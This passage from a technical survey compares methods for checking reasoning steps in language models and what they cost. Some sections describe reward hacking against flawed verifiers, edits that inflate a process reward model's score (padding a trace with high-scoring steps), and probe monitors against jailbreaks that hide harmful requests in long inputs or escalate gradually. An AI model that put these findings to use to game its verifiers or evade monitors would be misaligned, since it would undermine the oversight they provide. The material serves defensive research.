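| Measures recall only | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
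| Checks sufficiency only | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks the decision only | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |

The model improved with every flawed verifier whose selection error was below 0.1. It ended below its starting quality of 0.73 with every one whose error was about 0.2 or above, though the drop was sometimes smaller than the margin of error. A verifier that scores explanations much too low can still be a good training signal if it ranks them correctly, as was the case for the one with the outdated rules.

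Arunkumar and colleagues argue that generous verifiers are more dangerous than strict ones. They define damage as the quality lost compared with training on the exact measure, and fit it with

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produce an update,

where β is 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. This difference depends on the last factor. The sufficiency verifier and the one with 15 percent random errors had similar selection errors and did about the same total damage. The generous one only looks worse because it did that damage in about 60 percent of the steps. A difference that matters more in practice is what developers would notice. With random errors, the verifier's score was low at the end of training, a sign that something was wrong. With the generous verifier, it was nearly perfect.

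The researchers measured the selection errors in the table in an audit after this training but before they tried to replicate it, so the formula describes the first set of runs and is a prediction only for the second. In the replication, they used different software and varied the model, the numerical precision and the amount of initial training. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. Generous verifiers were clearly worse this time, even without any weighting. In matched runs, the sufficiency verifier reduced quality by 0.08 to 0.09, while random errors at a 15 percent rate reduced it by 0.01 to 0.02.

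The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused an average loss of 0.22 in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new ones. The formula predicted a loss of 0.31 for the first replication run, but the actual loss was 0.08. The researchers tested several possible reasons, including the number of trained weights and their precision, and none explained the difference. They found that a model has to be reasonably good at the task to exploit the verifier. A Phi-3.5-mini model lost almost nothing until extra initial training made it better at explaining decisions, after which it lost 0.09.

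An exact measure can also fail to capture what people want. When the researchers tested the padded explanations on access rules from real software, the explanations had a higher average quality score, 0.78, than any other model's, because mentioning nearly everything happened to raise the score on these rules. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the overall score did not reveal the padding.

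All of this concerns explanations of access decisions by small models, which isn't quite the same as scoring steps in a solution. But the pattern matches the reward hacking that Rahman and colleagues saw when they trained a model on a PRM's scores. A similar audit of a PRM would need pairs of traces whose quality is known, and a set of planted errors would be a reasonable start.

### Stress-testing a PRM

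Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for traces that a PRM overrates. They edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems so that the final answer became wrong. An edit counts as a failure of the PRM if it raises the score of the whole trace. The edits fall into 25 categories, one for each combination of five kinds and five sizes, and the search keeps the worst failure it finds in each.

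The main test used the process reward model (PRM) Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 problems, with 45 edits per problem. There were 44 failures when the trace's score was the mean of its step scores, and one when it was the minimum. The largest of the 44 raised the score by 0.294, and nearly all of them involved edits that added steps the PRM scored highly. Even harmless filler had this effect.

The reason is arithmetic. If a trace has k steps with a mean score of r, adding m steps with a mean score of u changes the overall mean by

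m/(k + m) × (u − r).

Adding steps to a trace raises its mean score whenever the new steps score higher on average than the old ones, but it can never raise the minimum. One of the faulty pens traces scored earlier had four steps, with a mean of 0.81 and a minimum of 0.30. Adding four steps that each score 0.98 raises the mean to 0.895 and leaves the minimum at 0.30.

The minimum step score can still rise if an edit removes or rewrites the lowest-scoring step. It also offers no protection when the PRM gives every wrong step a high score. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, using the minimum instead of the mean reduced the number of failures from 41 to 19 and the largest score increase from 0.232 to 0.020.

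Counting failures can be misleading because many of them raise the score only a little. A different PRM, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of failures under both rules, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. Even for the Qwen PRM with the mean, the share of problems with a failure falls from 17 percent to 4 percent if only increases of more than 0.1 count as failures.

### Repairing the failures

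Shihab and Afrin then briefly trained the Qwen PRM to give the failures lower scores. A new search found one failure instead of 44, with an increase of just 0.0012. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the repair because the two searches were not matched.

A stricter version repaired the PRM on half of the problems and ran the same search on the other half before and after the repair. The PRM failed on 8 of the 54 test problems before and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst failure was still more than half as bad as before. The repaired PRM was also better at ranking correct traces above corrupted ones (AUROC rose from 0.88 to at least 0.91), though its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

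Training on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well for the repair as carefully searching for varied failures. All the failures used for the repair were of one kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing one kind of failure protects against others.

Shihab and Afrin prove that a PRM can be far from safe even after it has been repaired in most categories. Suppose all 25 categories contain an equally bad failure, and a repair eliminates it in 24 of them. The average severity falls by 96 percent, but the worst failure is as bad as before. An attacker who can search for the remaining category will care only about that worst failure. In a simulation with 576 categories, the worst remaining failure was still 62 percent as severe as the original worst one after repairs to 96 percent of the categories.

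A guarantee about the worst failure requires some knowledge of how different the untested failures can be. If tested failures now have a severity of at most ε, every possible failure is within a distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

Shihab and Afrin estimated ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and r = 1 for their 25 categories, which gives a limit of 0.48. If r were 0, the limit would be 0.02, but their estimate of r stayed at 1 even after they had tested 20 of the categories. They don't treat the limit as a guarantee, since the true L may be larger and 25 categories are far from covering everything someone could write. Nobody has a good way to measure r or L for reasoning in ordinary language.

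### Training a PRM against a model that tries to fool it

Developers can expose a PRM to new errors throughout training instead of repairing it afterward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) presents a method called *APRM*, in which a second model, the generator, rewrites correct steps to make them wrong, and the PRM has to detect the errors. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B, and training alternates between them.

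| Result | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, PRM accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong step, PRM rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| Step still correct, PRM rejects it | −1 | −1 |

A program checks whether the rewritten step is really wrong by comparing it with the corresponding step in a reference solution, using methods such as algebra, numerical tests and unit checks. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the rest are errors from the current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier errors are included so that the PRM can still detect them.

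The generator's errors became subtler during training. On a problem about dice, it at first miscounted the odd faces. Later, its calculations were all correct, but it took a plain average of two probabilities when the problem called for a weighted one. A PRM trained only on arithmetic errors like 4 × 24 = 84 might well miss the later mistake.

Juneja and colleagues used the finished PRM to guide four open models of 12 to 120 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They report average accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing PRM, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions unlike the training problems. The gains calculated from the paper's individual scores are smaller, at about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The average gain on OlympiadBench, which also differs from the training problems, is 5.2 points,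 so the reported 5.3 may be the OlympiadBench figure.

The PRM also worked as a training reward. Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8 percent on MATH-500 when trained on the PRM's scores, compared with 80.0 percent when the reward depended only on final answers. At least in this run, the model did not learn to raise its PRM score at the expense of accuracy.

These results measure how well the models solve problems. They don't show how well the finished PRM would resist a new attacker, because Juneja and colleagues did not freeze it and let one adapt to it, as Shihab and Afrin did after their repair. APRM also often accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues think this happened because the generator rarely produced such errors. They prove that an idealised version of this game settles into an equilibrium, but they don't claim that the actual training reaches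 it.

### Probes in deployed systems

Optimising against a probe can change the hidden states until the probe no longer detects what it was trained to detect. Whether this happens seems to depend on how the probe is used in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites other work from the same year in which a probe stayed largely reliable even when its score was used in training, as long as no gradient passed through it. Without that gradient, training could still reward a good score, but it could not directly calculate which changes to the hidden states would produce one.

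The best evidence on probes under attack comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which use them to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The topic of a request is probably easier to read from hidden states than an arithmetic error such as 4 × 24 = 84, so a probe for wrong reasoning steps could be much easier to defeat.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for screening questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of conversations to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05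 percent.

Anthropic then paid people to attack it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on all eight.

This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the new system is more robust than its predecessor, which used two external classifiers and no probe. Attackers found five serious weaknesses in that version in 569,000 attempts. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one weakness or none about half the time. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme didn't find a universal jailbreak for the earlier version either, but expert attackers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

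The system is strong partly because it combines different kinds of verifier. On a fixed set of past attacks, the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Two external classifiers had more mistakes in common, so combining them helped less. Ni and colleagues saw a similar benefit on reasoning steps when they combined ReProbe's scores with a PRM's.

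Cunningham and colleagues also faced a problem that affects reasoning probes. Their labels apply to whole conversations, just as a final-answer label applies to a whole trace, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag harmless openings in conversations that later turn harmful. They gave most weight in training to the passages the probe rated as most harmful, and averaged its output over 16 tokens so that a single high value could not trigger an alarm. The same changes might help a probe trained only on final-answer labels, but nobody in this work tried that.

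Google DeepMind's probes monitor requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on several kinds of input, most of which were missing from the training data or differed from it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each method missed. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify each request.

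| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Requests within very long inputs | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| New disguises written by a model | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in the long inputs, some of which ran to almost a million tokens. It averages its output over the whole input, so a short harmful passage hardly affects the result. The improved probe averages its output over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A PRM that averages its step scores has the same weakness as the simple probe, and a similar remedy.

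These miss rates depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose it mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary requests, and the improved probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of them. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but interrupt more innocent users. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors overall than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

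Improving the probe's design helped least against the new disguises, and the improved probe still missed 42.5 percent of them. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

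## What checking costs and when it pays

Checking uses resources that could otherwise go to generating more solutions. It adds computation at each step, increases waiting time, and requires memory for the verifier, as well as one-time labeling and training.

### Operations, memory and time

A *forward pass*, in which a model processes a text once, takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2PT operations to read or write T tokens. An 8-billion-parameter generator performs about 530 billion operations to write a 33-token step. A PRM with 7 billion parameters performs another 460 billion to read the step, adding 88 percent to the generator's computation. A probe with 10 million parameters adds about 0.1 percent. At two bytes per parameter, the PRM also takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, while the probe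 takes up 20 megabytes.

The rule omits attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed count. In each layer, attention takes about 4dT operations for a token with T tokens before it, and the rest of the layer takes 8d² + 4dm, where d is the width of the hidden state and m is the width of the MLP. The two are equal when T = 2d + m. For d = 4,096 and m = 14,336, which are typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, T is about 22,500 tokens.

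The 88 percent overhead also depends on the PRM keeping its hidden states from one step to the next. If the software makes it reread the whole trace after every step, it reads ten steps' worth of text instead of four for a trace of four equally long steps, and the overhead rises to 219 percent.

A model can read a finished step much faster than it can write one, even if both take the same number of operations. To write each token, the hardware has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, and it can't start on the next token until that one is finished. When a model reads a 33-token step, the hardware fetches the weights once and uses them for all 33 tokens. In Montgomery and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter model took 1,434 seconds to write 32 solutions to a competition problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scored them in 1.66 seconds. The verifier used 2 percent as many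 operations as the generator but took 0.1 percent as long.

The one-time computation can be much larger. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to train a model to predict recoverability. They sampled ten continuations from every step of about 32,500 solutions, or roughly 2.7 million continuations at 8.4 steps per solution. If the average continuation is half as long as a full solution, this takes as much computation as solving about 1.4 million problems. Spread over ten million later problems, it adds 14 percent to the computation for each. Spread over ten thousand, the labels would take far more computation than everything else. ReProbe avoids this computation because it doesn't use rollouts.

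### The cost of an accepted step

Suppose a system draws a step, checks it, and draws again until the verifier accepts one. Let the cost of writing a step be 1, the cost of the check c, and the share of steps accepted a. If the draws are independent, the average number of draws is

1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … = 1/a,

so the cost per accepted step is

(1 + c)/a.

In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, the verifier accepts 86.5 percent. Each accepted step therefore takes about 2.2 times (1.875/0.865) as much compute as generating one step without checking if the verifier is the PRM, and 1.16 times as much if it is the probe.

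False alarms raise this cost because the system has to replace correct steps. If a share e of steps is wrong, and the verifier catches a share d of the wrong steps and rejects a share f of the correct ones, then

a = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d).

The table uses e = 0.05 and d = 0.8, as in the example.

| False alarms (f) | Steps accepted (a) | Cost with the PRM | Cost with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
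| 0% | 96.0% | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 86.5% | 2.2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 9.4 | 5.0 |

The last row is realistic for a weak verifier. To catch 95 percent of errors in word problems, CRV had to reject 80 percent of the correct steps.

The formula also underestimates the draws needed if rejections cluster on a few hard steps. Suppose the verifier accepts 95 percent of draws at nine steps out of ten, but only 10 percent at the tenth. The average acceptance rate is still 86.5 percent, but the system needs an average of 1.95 draws per step instead of the 1.16 the formula predicts.

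Fadeeva and colleagues ran a method close to this calculation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model proposes a step, and the system accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α,

where V is a PRM's score for the step, Q is the predicted recoverability of the trace so far, and α sets how strict the system is. After five rejections, the system chooses among the five rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. With independent draws and 86.5 percent accepted, five rejections in a row would happen about once in 22,000 steps. With α = 1, they happened at 11 percent of steps on MATH and 46 percent on average over five datasets. The acceptance rule is stricter than in the example, which explains part of the difference, but a limit on retries is clearly necessary.

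### Checking steps or starting again

The alternative is to let the model write more complete solutions. Suppose a step is right with probability p when unchecked and q when accepted, and one wrong step ruins a trace. An unchecked system has to write 1/pⁿ traces on average to get one with n correct steps. Checking every step is cheaper if

(q/p)ⁿ > (1 + c)/a.

In the running example, p is 0.95 and q is 855/865, or 0.988. If the probe and the PRM are equally accurate, the probe is worth running in traces of four or more steps and the PRM in traces of 20 or more. This calculation slightly understates the value of checking, because the unchecked system also needs some way to recognise the correct trace. But models often recover from a wrong step, which favours not checking.

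Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of computation directly, though with checks of whole solutions. Their verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it checks each of S solutions V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

C = S(1 + λV).

For their trained verifiers, λ is 2. Checking a solution 32 times therefore brings its cost to 65 times that of writing it.

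With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the verifier matched the accuracy of a majority vote using a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much computation. The table shows how much computation verification needed, compared with voting, to reach the same accuracy and a higher one.

| Model and problems | To match voting | To beat voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for a 3.8% gain |
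| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for a 2.5% gain |

Verification is more accurate than voting at large budgets because voting stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, the verifier was almost twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times as much computation. Singhi and colleagues also estimated the best way to divide a growing compute budget C. The number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so a system with ten times the budget should write 3.7 times as many solutions and check each 2.5 times as often.

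This comparison changes when the verifier only reads solutions and generates no text. Montgomery and colleagues added the scores of their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to a vote among 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Accuracy rose from 66.6 percent with a plain vote to 69.1 percent with the best combination of votes and scores. Taking the single highest-scoring solution gave 60.8 percent, so the verifier helped only when combined with voting.

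Montgomery and colleagues also compared the small verifier with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks. With two checks per solution, Heimdall became the better choice only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes on one high-end GPU. Either budget is enough for the generator to write about 30 to 35 solutions. The small verifier is the better choice for a user who can't wait that long. But it doesn't check the reasoning steps, because they remove the thinking trace and score only the write-up that follows it.

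Fadeeva and colleagues give a step-level comparison. The generator has 1.5 billion parameters and the PRM has 7 billion, so the PRM takes almost five times as many operations to read a step as the generator takes to write it. The last row of the table shows their own method with α = 10, which writes five traces and takes a vote among them.

| Method | Correct on MATH | Average over five datasets | Trillions of operations per MATH problem |
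|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 70.6% | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Vote among 25 | 76.5% | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Vote among 5, weighted by PRM scores | 78.0% | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by PRM scores | 80.5% | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search on the PRM's step scores | 77.4% | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Accept or redraw each step, then vote | 81.1% | 63.1% | 290.2 |

With roughly equal computation, five traces scored by a process reward model (PRM) beat 25 unscored traces on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data, but did worse on average across all five datasets. Beam search did worse on average than a single unchecked trace, despite using about 160 times as much computation. It keeps only the steps that the PRM scores highest, so on unfamiliar tasks it also selects for steps that the PRM overrates.

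Accepting or redrawing each step gave the best average, but the figure of 290 trillion holds only if the models for V and Q share most of their computation. Running them separately, as the experiment did, would take about 470 trillion. Replacing both with probes of 19 million parameters greatly reduces the computation. With α = 20, this version averaged 56.2 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for a vote among 25, and the generator wrote 27 percent fewer tokens.

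Another way to save is to use a strong model only as the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares GPT-4o solving 181 mathematics problems by itself with GPT-4o checking the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model. It reports the same accuracy for both, but solving took 483 GPT-4o tokens per problem and checking took 193. This saves money for someone who pays for GPT-4o by the token and can run the small model cheaply.

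### When a small model drafts the steps

Checking can also make reasoning faster than it would be with no checks at all. In *speculative reasoning*, a small model drafts each step, and a large model writes the step only if the draft fails a check. If a draft takes a share t of the time in which the large model would write the step, the check takes a share u, and a share a of drafts pass, the time per step is

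t + u + (1 − a).

The system saves time whenever t + u < a. With t = 0.2, u = 0.1 and a = 0.7, it needs 60 percent of the usual time.

The saving is mostly in time, not in operations. Before the large model can write a step, it has to process all the earlier accepted drafts, and reading takes as many operations as writing. It avoids that work only for drafts that come after the last step it writes.

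In *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026), the small model drafts up to five steps, and the large model writes its own version of each at the same time. The small model then judges whether the two versions of each step mean the same thing and gives a probability for its verdict. If that probability is below 0.9, the large model judges instead. The system keeps the drafts before the first mismatch, and if it keeps none, the large model writes the next step.

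The large model still writes a version of every step, so ConfSpec saves no operations. It is faster because the large model can work on five steps in parallel. The check tests only whether the two models agree, so a wrong step passes if both make the same mistake, such as writing 4 × 24 = 84 instead of 96.

The table shows how the threshold affects ConfSpec with DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems.

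| Who judges the drafts | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts, the large model writes alone | 82.0% | 1.00 |
| The small model, always | 60.9% | 2.17 |
| The small model if at least 80% sure | 72.6% | 1.83 |
| The small model if at least 90% sure | 81.5% | 1.68 |
| The small model if at least 95% sure | 81.7% | 1.56 |
| The large model, always | 81.8% | 1.42 |

At the 0.9 threshold, the system is two thirds faster and loses only half a point of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds little speed and loses another 9 points. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy drops from 69 to 49 percent. A developer would therefore have to tune the threshold carefully for each pair of models.

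With the Qwen3 models, the speed-up was only 1.30 times. The small model ran on a third GPU in addition to the large model's two, so total GPU time per problem fell by 11 percent with the DeepSeek models but rose by 15 percent with the Qwen3 models. ConfSpec can be combined with ordinary speculative decoding, in which the large model checks drafted tokens instead of steps. Together they were on average 2.04 times as fast as the large DeepSeek model alone, and 2.24 times as fast on MATH problems.

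Liu and He also tested *SpecReason*, in which the large model scores each draft. With a lenient threshold, it matched ConfSpec's speed-up of 1.72, but accuracy fell to 64.8 percent. A strict threshold raised accuracy to 76.5 percent but made the method slightly slower than the large model alone. A method that uses a separate judge model for the comparison kept accuracy at 81.3 percent with a speed-up of 1.39.

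### SpecGuard: checking drafts with internal signals

*SpecGuard*, which Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, published in April, checks drafts without asking a second model. The small model writes 16 candidates for the next step, and the system picks the one most similar in meaning to the rest. It then computes two numbers from the model's own values. One is the probability of the least likely token in the step. The other measures how strongly each token draws on the question and the accepted steps, again using the lowest value in the step. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1, the system accepts the step if

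0.3 × probability score + 0.7 × grounding score ≥ 0.7.

Otherwise the large model writes 16 candidates, and the system picks among those in the same way.

With Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SpecGuard solved 85.4 percent of the MATH problems. The large model alone solved 83.0 percent, or 84.9 percent with majority voting. On GSM8K, SpecGuard raised accuracy from 94.7 to 95.8 percent. It took up to 11 percent less time than a similar method that runs a PRM on every draft, but that comparison doesn't show whether SpecGuard is faster than the large model alone.

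By the operations rule, there would be none. With k candidates per step, the main costs in Purohit and colleagues' analysis are

k × draft cost + (1 − a) × k × large-model cost.

Sixteen drafts by the small model already take 3.4 times as many operations as one step by the large model. A version with a single draft takes about a fifth as many operations as the large model's step and still solved 83.6 percent of the MATH problems, so it achieves most of the possible saving. Neither version is well suited to catching an error such as 4 × 24 = 84, since a model can write that line with high probability while drawing on the right numbers.

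### Checking only the doubtful steps

If a cheap test, or *gate*, examines every step at cost g and sends a share s of them to a check of cost h, the cost per step is

1 + g + s × h.

A PRM has to read everything before the step it judges, which limits how much a probe can save by choosing the steps to check. If the probe flags 13.5 percent of the steps in a 20-step trace, the last flagged step comes about 70 percent of the way through on average, so the PRM's overhead falls from 88 percent to about 61 percent. It would fall to 12 percent if the PRM could read only the flagged steps. Selective checking saves much more when most of the compute goes to generating text, such as alternative steps or detailed critiques.

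*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 tasks that involved repairing faults in real software. In a preliminary study, the agent wrote several candidate actions and chose between them. When it did this at every step, it solved 76.0 percent of tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost. When it did this only as it was finishing a task, in 4 percent of steps, it solved 76.6 percent at 1.29 times the normal cost.

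Their cost formula accounts for the long history that an agent processes again at every step. If x is the normal cost of input, y the normal cost of output, n the number of candidates and s the share of steps checked, the total is

(1 − z){x[1 + αs(n − 1)] + y[1 + s(n − 1)] + s(x + βy)} + gate cost.

Here α is the discount price of input that the system has already processed, β is the length of a verdict relative to an action, and z is the share of steps that the agent saves by making better choices. With invented values of x = 0.8, y = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 1, z = 0 and n = 3, and a free gate, checking every step raises the cost to 2.56 times the normal amount, while checking 4 percent of steps raises it to 1.06 times the normal amount.

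For the full system, Zou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to score each proposed action. If the score is low, the agent writes alternatives and the verifier chooses one. With the MiniMax-M2.7 agent, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.5 to 77.2 percent at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the verifier had not been trained on, it rose from 72.6 to 74.3 percent at 1.13 times the cost.

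These costs exclude the small model, which has to read the history and write an assessment at every step. The gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about one point. One version of the verifier triggered a comparison at only 0.45 percent of steps, or about once in every five tasks, and still appeared to gain 1.5 points. The evidence that checking every step wastes money is stronger than the evidence that the trained gate picks the right steps.

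Other methods use the same idea for ordinary reasoning. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Derailer-Rerailer*, first test whether a model's reasoning is stable and run a full verification only if it isn't. They report accuracy gains of 8 to 11 percent and two to three times the efficiency of earlier verification methods. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to the verifier as the main resource to conserve, and uses fixed rules to remove impossible steps before calling it.

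A gate that calls for extra checks only when there are signs of doubt will miss confident mistakes, just as one that checks only close votes will miss unanimous errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the gate as it runs, to limit how often a lighter check disagrees with a more resource-intensive one when the system relies on the lighter check alone.

### The methods side by side

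The table combines the costs in this section with figures from the sections on each method. The results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which methods are better.

| Method | Extra work while running | Waiting time | Once-only work | Example result, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM (7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter generator) | 88% more operations, or 2.2 times the total with resampling | One reading of each step | Human labels or rollouts, then training | Choosing among up to 10 traces: 59.8% to 61.5% |
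| ReProbe | 0.1% more operations, or 1.16 times the total with resampling | Almost none | Labels and 4 to 32 GPU-hours for each generator | Same test: 59.8% to 62.8% at best |
| LogicTrack | Translation, judgement and solver for each step, with up to two retries | Before each new step | None | GPT-4o-mini, eight datasets: 70.7% to 78.5% |
| VeryTrace | Translation and audits, for up to five rounds | After each complete trace | None | Qwen3-Next, robot planning: 60.3% to 89.3% |
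| SAFE | An 8-billion-parameter verifier for each step | Before each new step | Training the verifier | Document questions: 76.7% to 85.6% |
| interwhen | At most 1.5 times the tokens in early tests | None expected on correct traces | Writing the properties | Map questions: 74.7% to 84.7% |
| Voting on steps (MAKER) | About three calls per move | Calls for one move can run in parallel | None | 1,048,575 moves without an error |
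| CRV | A graph for every step | Too slow for routine use | A transcoder for every layer | Arithmetic: catches 95% of errors with 37% false alarms |
| Latent Thinking Optimization | Several attempts and a small classifier | Until the attempts finish | Training on final answers | Huginn, GSM8K: 32.6% to 38.5% |
| ConfSpec | A small model on an extra GPU, while the large one still writes every step | 1.68 times as fast | None | DeepSeek models: 82.0% to 81.5% |
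| SpecGuard | 16 drafts for each step | Up to 11% less than with a PRM | None | MATH: 83.0% to 85.4% |
| SWE-Verifier | 9% higher cost, not counting the small verifier | A score before each action | 30,000 labelled actions | Software repairs: 75.5% to 77.2% |
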